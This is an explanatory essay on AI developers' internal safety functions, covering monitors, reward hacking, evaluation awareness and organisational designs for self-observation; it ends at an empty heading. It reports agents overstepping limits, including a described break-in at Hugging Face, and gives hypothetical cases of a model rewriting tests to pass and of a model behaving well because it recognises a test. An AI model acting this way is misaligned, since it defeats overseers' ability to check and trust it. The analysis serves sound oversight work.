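# How AI developers organise their safety functions, and where self-monitoring fails

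## What a safety function watches and who does the watching

An AI developer's safety function is all the people, rules and tools inside the company meant to find and limit dangers from its models and its own conduct. It includes researchers who test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, engineers who write programs that scan a model's actions for theft or sabotage, and committees that advise on whether to release a model. A monitor is any person, team or program that observes a model or a unit of the company and reports anything that looks wrong.

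Most of this work is self-monitoring, meaning that the observer is part of the organisation it observes, is paid by it, or was built by it. In November 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One practical advantage is that, unlike outsiders who arrive at launch, insiders can test a model during training and change its safeguards before release.

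### The models and the organisation

Watching a model means finding out what it can do and what it actually does. Developers' published policies deal mostly with ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protections. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, is the point at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The dangers the policies cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, all of which concern what a model can do. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI explicitly listed misalignment or loss of control, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions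 or slips out of its control.

That emphasis quickly became outdated, and a safety function now has to watch AI systems' conduct as closely as their abilities. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts a string of cases, disclosed by leading developers since July 2026, in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) overstepped their limits.

Watching the organisation means watching its decisions, its shortcuts and its compliance with its own rules. A manager might bring a launch forward by a week, and the evaluators might drop their slowest test to meet the date. An engineer might leave a test environment connected to the internet because closing the connection would hold up a colleague. Tests of the model may not reveal either lapse, since the fault lies with people. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies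 could implement an internal audit function* that weak access controls, poor oversight and flawed safety processes can make a catastrophe more likely, and that these problems fall largely outside the tests developers run on models.

Gomez and colleagues sort the checks into levels. At the model level, an auditor might check whether a filter reliably blocks harmful answers. At the system level, the auditor checks who can reach an unreleased version of the model and whether the logs capture what it does. At the governance level, the auditor checks who may approve a release and who may override a refusal. The researchers think findings about a model become outdated quickly, because new designs and new jailbreaks (prompts that get past a safeguard) keep arriving, while findings about decision rights last longer. They base this view on reasoning rather than measurement, and it would hold less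 well for a company that reorganises every few months.

On paper, developers accept that someone should watch the company too. All twelve policies METR compared contain some provision for accountability, though METR describes these provisions as intentions.

A single event can call for both kinds of watching. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He also blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right about the culture, closer monitoring of the agents would not remove the cause.

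### One model from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Job titles vary between developers, but people in much the same roles would review a hypothetical coding model at any of the large ones.

Researchers are the first to see reward hacking, where a model scores well in training without doing the task as intended. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training adjusts the model's behaviour towards whatever earns a higher score. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty calendar program, and the model earns a point if all the program's tests pass. The model can earn that point by fixing the fault or by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. If it rewrites the tests, training strengthens that habit. Researchers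 follow the average score and read samples of the model's work, but the average can rise in either case, and no team could read every attempt.

Some of the best evidence of how the model earned its point is in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. In the calendar case, the model might write that leap years are awkward and that it would be easier to make the test return true. A monitor that reads this can catch the cheat without inspecting the code. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines, issued in September 2026, advised developers to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score the model. This is presumably because a model that lost points for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

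Security staff monitor the same training, but they check which machines the model's code runs on, what networks it can reach and who holds the passwords. An alarm that concerns both the model's behaviour and the company's defences has to reach several teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI refers likely violations of a critical security boundary to its safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

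Evaluators test the model at intervals during training and again before release. They send it harmful requests and record whether it refuses. They also red-team it, which means trying to get round its safeguards, for example through role-play or repeated questioning. As Kumari notes, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. For example, a model might refuse a request at first but grant it at the tenth rephrasing.

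Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a subtler problem for evaluators because it may change how the model behaves. In a hypothetical test, the coding model manages email for an invented firm with two employees, and the first message contains the payroll password. If the model writes in its chain of thought that this looks like a test and leaves the password alone, the evaluators record good behaviour but learn little about what it would do with a real inbox. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as listed by The Indian Express, developers should also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which the finding blocks further progress.

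Safety functions also watch internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before the public can use it. An engineer might ask the coding model to repair the company's own training software overnight, using her permissions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November post, OpenAI's employees can give such a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The company says that it therefore relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, and looks above all for attempts to bypass restrictions or send data where it should not go. A December 2025 review of the field by Gomez and colleagues found that external checks still largely left out the risks of internal use before release.

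At this volume, programs have to do most of the watching. A basic measure of such a monitor is its detection rate, the share of real cases of misconduct that it flags. Suppose the coding model carries out 10,000 tasks in a week and oversteps its permissions in 50 of them. A monitor that flags 60 tasks, 40 of them correctly, has a detection rate of 40 in 50, or 80 per cent. Staff have to spend time on the 20 false alarms. The ten missed cases have no effect on the company until they do harm, and nobody there knows how many were missed. Developers can therefore estimate the detection rate only by running the monitor on cases where they already know the answer. According to Kumari, OpenAI has used recorded and simulated incidents for this.

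By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, the model has produced far more text than any committee could read, so a risk committee works from reports by the evaluators and security staff. OpenAI's risk committee, the Safety Advisory Group, also reviews and approves the company's threat models, which are written accounts of how a model might cause severe harm. Typically, the committee recommends, the chief executive decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. They all work from summaries of summaries, which can leave out important details. If an evaluator sees the model do something odd in three runs out of two hundred, the evaluator may write a paragraph about it, the committee may keep a clause, and the board may see only a green mark on a slide.

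Gomez and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage severe risks, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. The code lets developers choose who does the assessment.

After release, customers, journalists and independent researchers see the model too, so the developer no longer has nearly all the information about it. The developer's staff now have to look for misuse by the public as well as misconduct by the model.

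### Why it is hard to watch oneself

The people who do this work depend on the company they watch. It pays them, decides which systems they can access and supplies most of their information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a public dispute that grew out of this dependence. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment; two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They allege that the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says that they violated clear policies on sensitive information.

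Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut its ties with METR, but this has not happened so far. ITPro names METR among four outside evaluators with which the company has signed agreements. Under either account of the firings, though, the critics depended on OpenAI, which wrote the policies, judged whether they had broken them, and fired them. The three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which could occur even if the company had acted in good faith.

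Safety teams also depend, less visibly, on the company for their budgets. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells prospective investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety. It has also said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The figure covers one week and is the company's own count, so it is weak evidence of whether the share is enough. Whoever sets that share is also responsible for launch dates, which safety work may delay. Other industries try to reduce this kind of dependence by dividing duties. In the three lines model, those who do the work manage its risks, a second group challenges them, and internal audit, which reports to the board, checks both.

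Even wholly independent monitors would face a separate difficulty, because the models and people they watch can change their behaviour in response. A model can do this on the spot, as in the email test, or over the course of training, if the behaviour that survives is whatever the monitor failed to flag. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, calls its models' possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, so the admission does not show how large the effect is. People adapt as well. If a department's standing suffers with each incident it reports, its staff may report fewer incidents, and a manager who knows that auditors read the chat logs can phone colleagues instead.

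A week with no reported alarms may mean that nothing went wrong. It may also mean that the monitor missed a problem, that the model or the staff had learned how to avoid setting off the monitor, or that someone saw an alarm and thought it wiser not to pass it on.

Using software avoids the problem of human monitors fearing dismissal, but it creates a dependence on models, which now build much of the software that monitors them. Anthropic states in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the figure comes from internal records, that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", and that the filing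 does not state how much of the code is used without human changes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the figure, since it sells Claude as a programmer.

Even a much lower share would matter here, because the work includes safety checks. Business Standard lists automated evaluations and safety audits among the tasks for which Anthropic increasingly uses Claude. At OpenAI, Help Net Security reports, the system that monitors training sends suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning before the most serious cases reach staff. If one model writes the code that logs its successor's actions, and a close relative of both reads the logs, a blind spot they share could go undetected at every step. Human review is the obvious safeguard, and Anthropic says that its engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's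 work. But according to the same filing, the daily volume of code per engineer has grown to more than 45 times its 2024 average, and human reading speed has not increased to match.

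## Designs for an organisation that observes itself

Hiring more people to read the logs would ease the shortage of readers, but it would not settle whom they answer to, what they should look for, or whether anyone acts on what they find. Scholars of government, management and sociology worked on such questions for decades before AI developers faced them, and six of their accounts are still useful to anyone designing a safety function.

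A single case makes the designs easier to compare. Suppose the program that monitors the hypothetical coding model raised 240 alarms in September and 120 in October, while the model carried out about as many tasks as before. The head of safety has to explain the fall to the risk committee at the end of the week. She would like to call it progress, and it might be. Her next step depends on which design her company follows.

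### Wildavsky: evaluation against commitment

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, published "The Self-Evaluating Organization" in 1972. He imagined an organisation that continuously checks whether its programmes meet their goals and whether those goals are still worth pursuing. It would change or abolish programmes that fail, and its members would care about solving problems and have no loyalty to any particular programme. Wildavsky began by asking why so few organisations work like this and ended up wondering why any evaluate themselves at all.

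His answer was that evaluation weakens the commitment and support an organisation needs. Staff work hard on a programme because they believe in it, and clients and funders support it because they expect it to continue, but the evaluator's job is to doubt it. A developer that reopened the design of its next model every month would struggle to keep its engineers or to promise its customers anything, though it would be stuck with its first mistake if it never reopened the design.

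Change also leaves some people worse off, because those whose programme is found not to work may lose their budget, their standing or their jobs. If an organisation splits itself into evaluators and administrators, the administrators bear these losses and have good reason to tell the evaluators as little as possible. The organisation can instead shift the losses onto outsiders, which for an AI developer might mean leaving customers to discover the faults.

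If the head of safety follows Wildavsky, she asks who gains from each explanation of the 120 alarms. The team that installed a new safeguard in September would like the credit. The team that maintains the monitor would rather not learn that the monitor has broken, and the manager of the next launch wants the matter closed. She needs someone who has no stake in any of these programmes and enough standing to survive giving an unwelcome answer. Separation alone may not provide that standing. The American Evaluation Association (2025) records the worry that an independent evaluation unit can become isolated, and points out that an independent reporting line achieves little if the people who receive the reports lack the knowledge, information or attention to act on them.

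For thirty years scholars accepted Wildavsky's argument because it was plausible. Boyne, Gould-Williams and colleagues (2004) first tested it statistically in *Toward the Self-Evaluating Organization*. Six variables drawn from his essay together explained 46 per cent of the variation in how far public organisations evaluated themselves. Organisations did more of it where leaders supported it and employees took part, and less where more of their sub-units were evaluating at the same time. The finding about sub-units fits the idea that an organisation can question only so much of itself at once, and it gives a developer some reason to review its monitors a few at a time. But leaders may come to support what their staff already do, so the correlation does not show that their support leads to more evaluation. The study also explains only how much organisations evaluate themselves, not whether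 they benefit from it.

Conflict over jobs and budgets may not be the main obstacle. *Organizational Constraints on the Introduction of Program Evaluation*, a case study of a Montreal social service centre, describes an agency with growing needs and shrinking resources that wanted evaluation to help it decide where to spend, but developed a framework centred on compliance. The case study attributes this more to problems of organisational learning than to the politics that interested Wildavsky. This is only one agency, but the same shift is easy to imagine at an AI developer. A team asked whether its monitor catches misconduct might accurately reply that the monitor ran on all 10,000 tasks that week, which doesn't show how much misconduct it caught.

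### Landau: policies as hypotheses

Martin Landau, another American political scientist, was more hopeful. In "On the Concept of a Self-Correcting Organization" (1973), he proposed that organisations treat their policies as hypotheses. Each policy is a prediction that an action will have a certain result. Because the knowledge behind policies is always incomplete, some of these predictions will be wrong, and the organisation should look for them. This is close to Karl Popper's view of science, in which a theory becomes more credible by surviving serious attempts to refute it.

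Before the results arrive, staff have to state what they expect a policy to achieve and what would count as failure. If the head of safety decides which alarm figures would indicate a failed safeguard only after seeing them, she will probably conclude that the safeguard succeeded.

In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) developed the idea into a method borrowed from engineering. In 1952 a joint military and civilian group in the United States set out to reduce the failure rate of military electronics. It called for engineers to run new equipment through heat, cold and vibration for several thousand hours, so that the weak points would show before production began. The reasoning was that complex systems contain too many interactions for any designer to foresee, so engineers have to make the product fail and then remove the causes.

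Two of the techniques Landau and Chisholm describe would be easy to apply to a model monitor. In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, an engineer lists the ways each component can fail and traces how each failure affects the whole system. For example, the program that collects the coding model's logs might drop entries, cut off long ones or deliver them a day late, and each fault would hide different misconduct. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from a disaster, such as the model copying the company's code to an outside server unnoticed, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it.

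Landau and Chisholm want independent experts to do this work, with authority to question the people in charge, and they call the arrangement "institutionalizing disappointment". They also want spare capacity. They cite Chrysler, which copied the Japanese practice of keeping no inventory of parts and then had a strike idle 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. For a safety function, spare capacity might mean a second monitor. If each monitor misses 20 cases in 100, the pair misses only 4 when their failures are independent, but if both miss the same 20, the company gains nothing from paying for the second.

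Under this design, the head of safety writes down her preferred explanation, that the new safeguard halved the model's oversteps. She works out what else should then be true and asks a colleague to try to prove her wrong. If the safeguard caused the fall, it should have begun on the day the safeguard went live and appeared only in the kinds of task the safeguard covers. Reviewers who read a random sample of unflagged tasks should also find no more missed cases than they did in August.

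Landau and Chisholm recognise that organisations tend to suppress failures and punish whoever reports them. They cite the Vietnam War, when superiors rewarded positive reports that bore little relation to the truth. Their remedy relies on leaders who understand why disappointment is valuable, so it requires much of the attitude it is meant to produce. AI developers face a further problem, because some hypotheses, such as "this model will not help anyone build a weapon", are too dangerous to leave for events to refute. The company has to look for these failures in tests and simulations instead, and the quality of the simulation limits what it can find.

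The engineering methods have a long record with equipment, but there is much less evidence that they work on organisations. Landau and Chisholm give examples but do not compare organisations that correct themselves in this way with similar ones that do not. Some of their examples are also contestable. For instance, they argue that NASA's turn to efficiency virtually guaranteed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whereas the sociologist Diane Vaughan later blamed the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a flaw that has not yet caused a disaster.

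### Argyris and Schön: correcting the goal as well as the action

Landau's colleague may find the error and still say nothing. Chris Argyris, an American scholar of management, and the philosopher Donald Schön spent much of their careers studying why people often fail to raise problems they can see.

Argyris and Schön distinguish single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, people detect an error and correct their actions but keep the same goals and assumptions. A thermostat set to 20 degrees works this way. It turns on the heating when the room gets colder, but it can't revise the setting. In double-loop learning, people also change the goals, norms or assumptions that led to the error. Most corrections in a working organisation are single-loop, and most should be, because reconsidering the organisation's purpose after every software crash would leave little time for other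 work.

Double-loop learning demands more of an organisation, which has to open its assumptions, norms and objectives to confrontation and have opposing ideas to compare them with (Argyris, 1977, *Double loop learning in organizations*). Argyris thought paradoxes were more likely in older and more successful organisations, which had buried their deep-seated issues early in their development. AI developers are young, but some have become very successful very quickly, and a choice a company made when it had fifty employees may now underlie everything it does.

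*Organizational Learning* (Argyris and Schön, 1978) treats defensive routines, which are habits that protect people from embarrassment or threat, as the main barrier to learning. In a typical routine, a director tells her team to report every concern and also to avoid holding up the launch. Everyone notices that the two instructions conflict but behaves as though they did not. Nobody mentions the conflict or the fact that it has become unmentionable. If asked, the director would sincerely describe a culture of openness. Argyris and Schön call this description her espoused theory, and the rules that an observer could infer from her conduct her theory-in-use.

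Argyris used an exercise to show the gap. A participant writes down a difficult conversation on the right-hand side of a page and, on the left, what they thought but did not say. A monitoring engineer might write "The numbers look encouraging" on the right and "I changed the filter on 28 September and I have no idea whether that did it" on the left.

The single-loop question about the falling alarms is whether something broke. Perhaps a new log format stopped the filter from working properly; the engineers repair it, and the alarms return in November. The double-loop questions are less comfortable. Why does the company treat fewer alarms as success? Did anyone set the safety team a target for reducing them? Who noticed the fall in the first week of October, and why did the head of safety learn of it only a month later?

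Speaking candidly is risky for people who depend on those they would embarrass. A communication workshop would do little about the chilling effect that OpenAI's dismissed employees warned of. Another weakness of double-loop learning, which its admirers tend to overlook, is that questioning a goal does not guarantee a better one. A company could re-examine a safety limit, conclude that it was too strict and relax it, and this would also fit the definition of double-loop learning.

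Most of the direct evidence comes from Argyris's own teaching and consulting. He collected many written conversations in which people hid their reasoning and tried to win, and he published detailed accounts of managers who learned to do better. This is good evidence that defensive routines are common, but weaker evidence that his training removes them, because he usually ran the training and judged the results himself, and he seldom had a comparison group.

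### Beer: a channel round the managers

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, designed an organisation that depends less on candour. He worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and set out his viable system model in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and later books. The model lists the functions, numbered 1 to 5, that any organisation needs to survive in a changing environment.

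System 1 consists of the units that do the work. In an AI developer, these could be the teams that train, test and run models. System 2 keeps them from interfering with each other through shared schedules, log formats and definitions. System 3 manages the units' current work as a whole, allocating computing power and receiving their reports. System 4 looks outward and ahead, at new attacks, new laws and the next generation of models. System 5 sets the organisation's purpose and decides between System 3, which favours stability, and System 4, which favours change. The same person may serve in several of these systems. Beer also thought that each System 1 unit should contain all five functions on a smaller scale.

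The most important part for self-monitoring is a side channel that Beer labelled 3*. System 3 normally learns about the work from the units' managers, who have reasons to describe it favourably. Through 3*, System 3 bypasses the managers and sends someone to inspect the work directly. These audits are sporadic because the units would prepare for scheduled ones, and daily audits would mean System 3 was running the units itself. Beer also added an emergency alarm, which he called algedonic after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It rises to the top of the organisation if the levels below do not resolve the problem in time. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm follows a similar logic, with a deadline instead of a manager's discretion.

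Beer's reason for all these channels was the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of states that an observer can tell apart. Let *D* be the number of different disturbances that can hit a system and *R* the number of different responses available to whoever controls it. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of different outcomes, *O*, cannot fall below *D* divided by *R*. In logarithms, which measure variety in bits:

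log₂ *O* ≥ log₂ *D* − log₂ *R*

Ashby's slogan was that only variety can destroy variety. If a controller has 3 responses to 12 disturbances, at least one response has to cover four or more disturbances, so at least four different outcomes occur. To get a single acceptable outcome every time, the controller needs 12 responses.

Some responses violate this condition. Switching the model off leads to much the same outcome whatever the model was doing, so this one response can handle a hundred different disturbances, but it also stops the model's work. To keep the model running, a safety function with three responses to a system that can go wrong in hundreds of ways has to increase its own variety, by adding tools and skilled staff, or reduce the model's variety, by restricting what the model can access.

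Requisite variety also explains what is wrong with giving the head of safety only the total number of alarms. The total halves if every kind of alarm halves, but also if alarms about data leaving the company drop from 120 to zero while all the others stay the same. A committee that sees only the total cannot tell these cases apart, and it should worry about the second. Following Beer, the head of safety would ask for the alarms by type, ask whether another team had changed a shared definition (System 2) or whether customers had begun to set the model different work (System 4), and send someone to read the raw logs before the monitoring team had written its account of them.

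The model describes channels but not motives. An audit channel helps only if the people who receive its findings want to know them. If a company's System 5 were the source of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, as California alleges of OpenAI, 3* would deliver accurate reports to the people least inclined to act on them. Dividing an organisation into systems is also a matter of judgement. Faucheux and Makridakis quote the claim that the behaviour of any system depends on how the observer divides it up, and two consultants could divide the same developer into the five systems quite differently.

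Beer's most famous trial was Project Cybersyn, in which he helped Chile's government link factories by telex from 1971. The network proved useful during a truckers' strike in October 1972, but the coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could judge the full design. Consultants have since applied the model many times, mostly to diagnose a single organisation. This shows that they find it helpful, but it is little evidence of whether the model outperforms other approaches. *Control as an Organizational Process*, a study of feedback in one industrial plant that predates the model, gives some independent support to the underlying idea. The plant's many decentralised control loops together worked adequately in safety, where nobody could forecast the results of decisions with any accuracy. Ashby's law is a theorem and needs no field trial, but people who cite it rarely check whether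 its condition holds in a given company.

### Reflexive monitoring: an observer who intervenes

*Reflexive Monitoring in Action* (Van Mierlo, Regeer and colleagues, 2010) proposes an observer who joins a project early, stays with it and tries to change its course, unlike Beer's auditor, who arrives unannounced, looks and leaves. The guide was written for projects that wanted to transform Dutch farming, for example by growing crops with no net carbon emissions. Such projects change their objectives as they go and may show results only after years, so an expert who measured them against the original plan would learn little.

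The researchers place their method, reflexive monitoring, on two scales: how far a project aims at structural change, and how equally the participants contribute to finding a solution. Reflexive monitoring scores high on both, unlike classical project evaluation, which scores low.

The monitor here is a person, either a specialist or a member of the project team. Van Mierlo and colleagues describe the role as primarily that of "a facilitator who intervenes". The monitor compares where the project is with where it should be in the short term, then chooses a tool and acts. The intervention may be as small as a question. The monitor might point out that the same difficulty keeps coming up in meetings, that two groups keep disagreeing without knowing why, or that a new insight has led to no action. In a maize-growing project, the monitor regularly compared the project's activities with its ambitions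 and could show that they did not always match.

Van Mierlo and colleagues welcome the fact that observation changes what it observes. If the monitor interviews an interest group about the causes of emissions, the group's members start thinking about emissions. In most monitoring this would contaminate the data, but in their approach it is the purpose.

To investigate the alarms, the reflexive monitor would bring together the engineers who maintain the program, the researchers who trained the model and the staff who review flagged tasks. She might have each of them write down an explanation before hearing the others, then build a timeline of everything that changed in September and October. She would need this history because the figure of 120 alone doesn't explain the alarms. *Camping on Seesaws*, an essay on organisations that redesign themselves, argues that an organisation's current position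 matters less than how it got there and where it can go next. The timeline might show that the filter, the safeguard and the model's permissions all changed in the same week, and that each team knew about only one of the changes.

The method requires time, early access and a manager who will tolerate awkward questions. It also requires trust, because the monitor has little other means of influence. She can advise on who should attend a meeting, but she cannot stop a training run. In the guide, every intervention serves the project's ambitions, which are environmental. An AI project's ambition may be to produce the most capable coding model on the market by spring, and a good facilitator could help the team do that faster. To use the method for safety, a developer would have to include safety in the project's aims and give the monitor a way to escalate conflicts between them.

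*Reflexive Monitoring in Action*, an online introduction from Wageningen University & Research, describes the method's use in large programmes, which repeat a cycle of observation, analysis, joint reflection and adaptation, and in short projects, which usually get a one-off intervention. *Monitoring & evaluation for learning in rural innovation systems*, an annotated reading list, summarises mixed early results from Dutch agricultural networks. According to its summary, van Mierlo, Arkesteijn and Leeuwis found that analysing the wider system could make projects more reflective if the participants did it together, but that habitual ways of thinking and acting limited how much changed. Since they helped to create the method, their finding about habits is perhaps more convincing than their praise. Nobody appears to have tried the method on an AI developer's safety function.

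### Luhmann: the distinction nobody is looking at

All the designs so far rely on a better-placed observer to see what others miss. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann agreed that such an observer sees what others miss, but denied that this ever solves the problem.

Luhmann took from the mathematician George Spencer-Brown the idea that to observe something is to draw a distinction and mark one side of it. A doctor distinguishes ill people from healthy ones and marks a patient as ill. While she uses this distinction she cannot also observe it, because calling someone ill or healthy doesn't tell her whether that is a good way to sort people. Luhmann calls this the blind spot of the observation. A sociologist who watches the doctor can see how she sorts her patients, but he uses a distinction of his own, perhaps between diagnoses that insurers pay for and those they do not, so he has a blind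 spot too. The doctor can reflect on her own categories later, but then she is using new ones.

A blind spot in this sense differs from a missed case, which better engineering might catch. The monitor checks whether tasks exceed the model's permissions, and no improvement in its accuracy would lead it to flag permissions that are too generous. If the company adds a second program that compares the alarms with labels written by staff, that program will detect false alarms but treat the labels as correct. An auditor who checks the labels against company policy will, in turn, treat the policy as correct.

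That could produce the October figures if, in late September, someone widened the coding model's permissions so that half of what used to count as an overstep was now allowed. Alarms would fall from 240 to 120 even though the model behaved exactly as before, and an engineer would find no fault in the monitor. Following Luhmann, the head of safety would ask what distinction turns an event into an alarm, who drew it, and what it leaves out.

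Luhmann's posthumous *Organisation und Entscheidung* (2000) treats organisations as systems made up of decisions. On this view, an observation matters to a company only when a decision refers to it. An engineer may know about the widened permissions, but that knowledge has no effect on the organisation unless a decision refers to it.

The argument that every observer has a blind spot gives no reason to prefer one observer to another, and no point at which to stop adding them. We think this is a real limit on its use, but moving a blind spot can still be worthwhile. The company would do better to add a second observer who uses different categories from the first, such as a security specialist who asks what the model could reach, than to add another classifier trained on the same labels.

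Luhmann's account is a conceptual scheme. No experiment could refute its claim that every observation rests on a distinction, because any counterexample would itself be an observation. A developer could test a related claim, that observers with similar training and categories miss the same cases, by comparing what its monitors overlook.

### Combining the designs

A developer can borrow from several of these accounts, but not always through the same person, because Beer's audit channel relies on surprise and reflexive monitoring relies on trust. Engineers who tell a facilitator that they never tested the new filter will stop confiding in her if she then inspects their logs and reports to senior management. The World Bank's *Learning from Evaluation* describes this tension in the Bank's own self-evaluations, which come too late and draw the wrong type of lesson, while assigning and validating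 ratings distracts from learning. The Bank attributes these problems ultimately to putting accountability ahead of learning. A developer that wants both audit and reflexive monitoring probably needs two sets of people, and its staff need to know which set they are talking to.

| Design | Observer | Information source | Power | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildavsky's self-evaluating organisation | Members who feel no loyalty to a particular programme, or a separate evaluation unit | Comparison of results with goals | To propose changing or ending programmes, if leaders agree | Doubt erodes commitment, and those who would pay for change resist it |
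| Landau's self-correcting organisation | Independent experts who look for faults | Predictions stated in advance, deliberate failures, fault analysis | To challenge the people in charge | Relies on leaders who already welcome bad news |
| Argyris and Schön's double-loop learning | The members themselves, often with a trained facilitator | Open discussion, including what people normally leave unsaid | To question goals and assumptions | Defensive routines; the new goals may be worse |
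| Beer's viable system model | Senior management, through sporadic audits | Managers' reports, checked against the work itself | To direct the units and allocate their resources | Assumes that those at the top want the truth |
| Reflexive monitoring in action | A facilitator who stays with the project | Meetings, interviews, joint analysis | To ask, advise and convene | Cannot stop work, and serves the project's own ambitions |
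| Luhmann's second-order observation | Anyone who observes how another observer sorts things | The distinctions that the other observer uses | None specified | Each new observer has a blind spot, and nothing determines where to stop |

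## Placing safety staff: separate team, merged team or split responsibilities

A developer has to decide whom its safety staff work for. The head of safety who must explain October's alarms could run her own department, report to the head of research, or share the job with specialists in biology and security. Her position affects how soon she learns that someone has widened the model's permissions, how well she understands the change, and what she risks by objecting.

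### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and many other companies use the three lines model to divide responsibility for managing risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI developer could apply it. The people who build and sell the models are the first line. At a research lab, responsibility for the risks starts with the researcher who leads a project and rises to an executive such as the chief scientist. For example, the lead on a coding model would have to list the ways the model could overstep its permissions, install safeguards and report on whether they work.

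Staff in the second line draft policies, supply legal or technical knowledge that the builders lack, and check whether the safeguards work in practice. Schuett would give most of this work to the risk management and compliance teams and make a chief risk officer responsible for the whole process. Internal audit is the third line.

Which line a department belongs to depends on its duties, not its name. In Schuett's scheme, lawyers who only write opinions are in the second line, while lawyers responsible for ensuring compliance are in the first. The same applies to safety teams. Engineers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are helping to build it, and if they also test the refusals, they are evaluating their own work. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems from 2024 to July 2026, had both kinds of duties. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research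 as head of safety exits*, his work included aligning models and evaluating them for dangerous capabilities.

Even a textbook second line is independent only of the project it challenges. It is still part of management, so the chief executive can overrule it or cut its budget.

The model is popular nonetheless. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it is weak. For example, a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions may have been wrong.

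Schuett cites critics who say the second line can fail in several ways. Its staff may work so closely with the people seeking profit that they adopt the same attitude to risk, or they may lack the skill to challenge those people. They may also not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. In 2022 Schuett saw no sign that the large technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted the model, although the large companies did have internal auditors.

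### What each placement gains and loses

The three lines model assigns duties but doesn't specify where in the organisation the people who challenge the builders should work. Suppose again that someone widened the coding model's permissions in late September, which halved the number of alarms.

A separate safety team has its own head and budget, and the head of research cannot reassign its members. It can therefore report that the fall in alarms is not an improvement, and doing so doesn't contradict its own boss. But the researchers probably agreed on the wider permissions in a meeting that nobody from the safety team attended. By the time the team finds out, customers may have products that depend on the new permissions and would break if they were narrowed. The team may also misjudge the change if it doesn't know how the researchers trained the model.

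If the company merges safety into research, a safety researcher can attend that meeting and propose narrower permissions in September, when the change takes an afternoon. She also knows the training method, because she helped to design it. But the manager who decides her pay also has to deliver the model. This usually causes no conflict, but it may in the week before a launch, and the manager can then settle the disagreement privately, without the risk committee learning of it.

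A company can also split the responsibility by subject, giving biological risk to one senior person and cyber risk to another, each inside a team that knows the field. A general safety team would struggle to match their depth of knowledge. This arrangement is weaker against dangers that cross subjects. If a coding model finds a flaw in the company's own training system and uses it to alter its successor's training, that is both a cyber problem and a problem of AI systems improving themselves. Each specialist may assume that the other is dealing with it, which is one of the gaps in coverage that Schuett wants the three lines model to close. The number of possible overlaps also grows quickly, from three pairs among three subjects to 28 among eight. Someone above the specialists can look for these overlaps if they have the time and enough technical knowledge.

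A developer can combine features of these arrangements. For example, it could seat safety staff beside the researchers but have someone outside research decide their pay.

### OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

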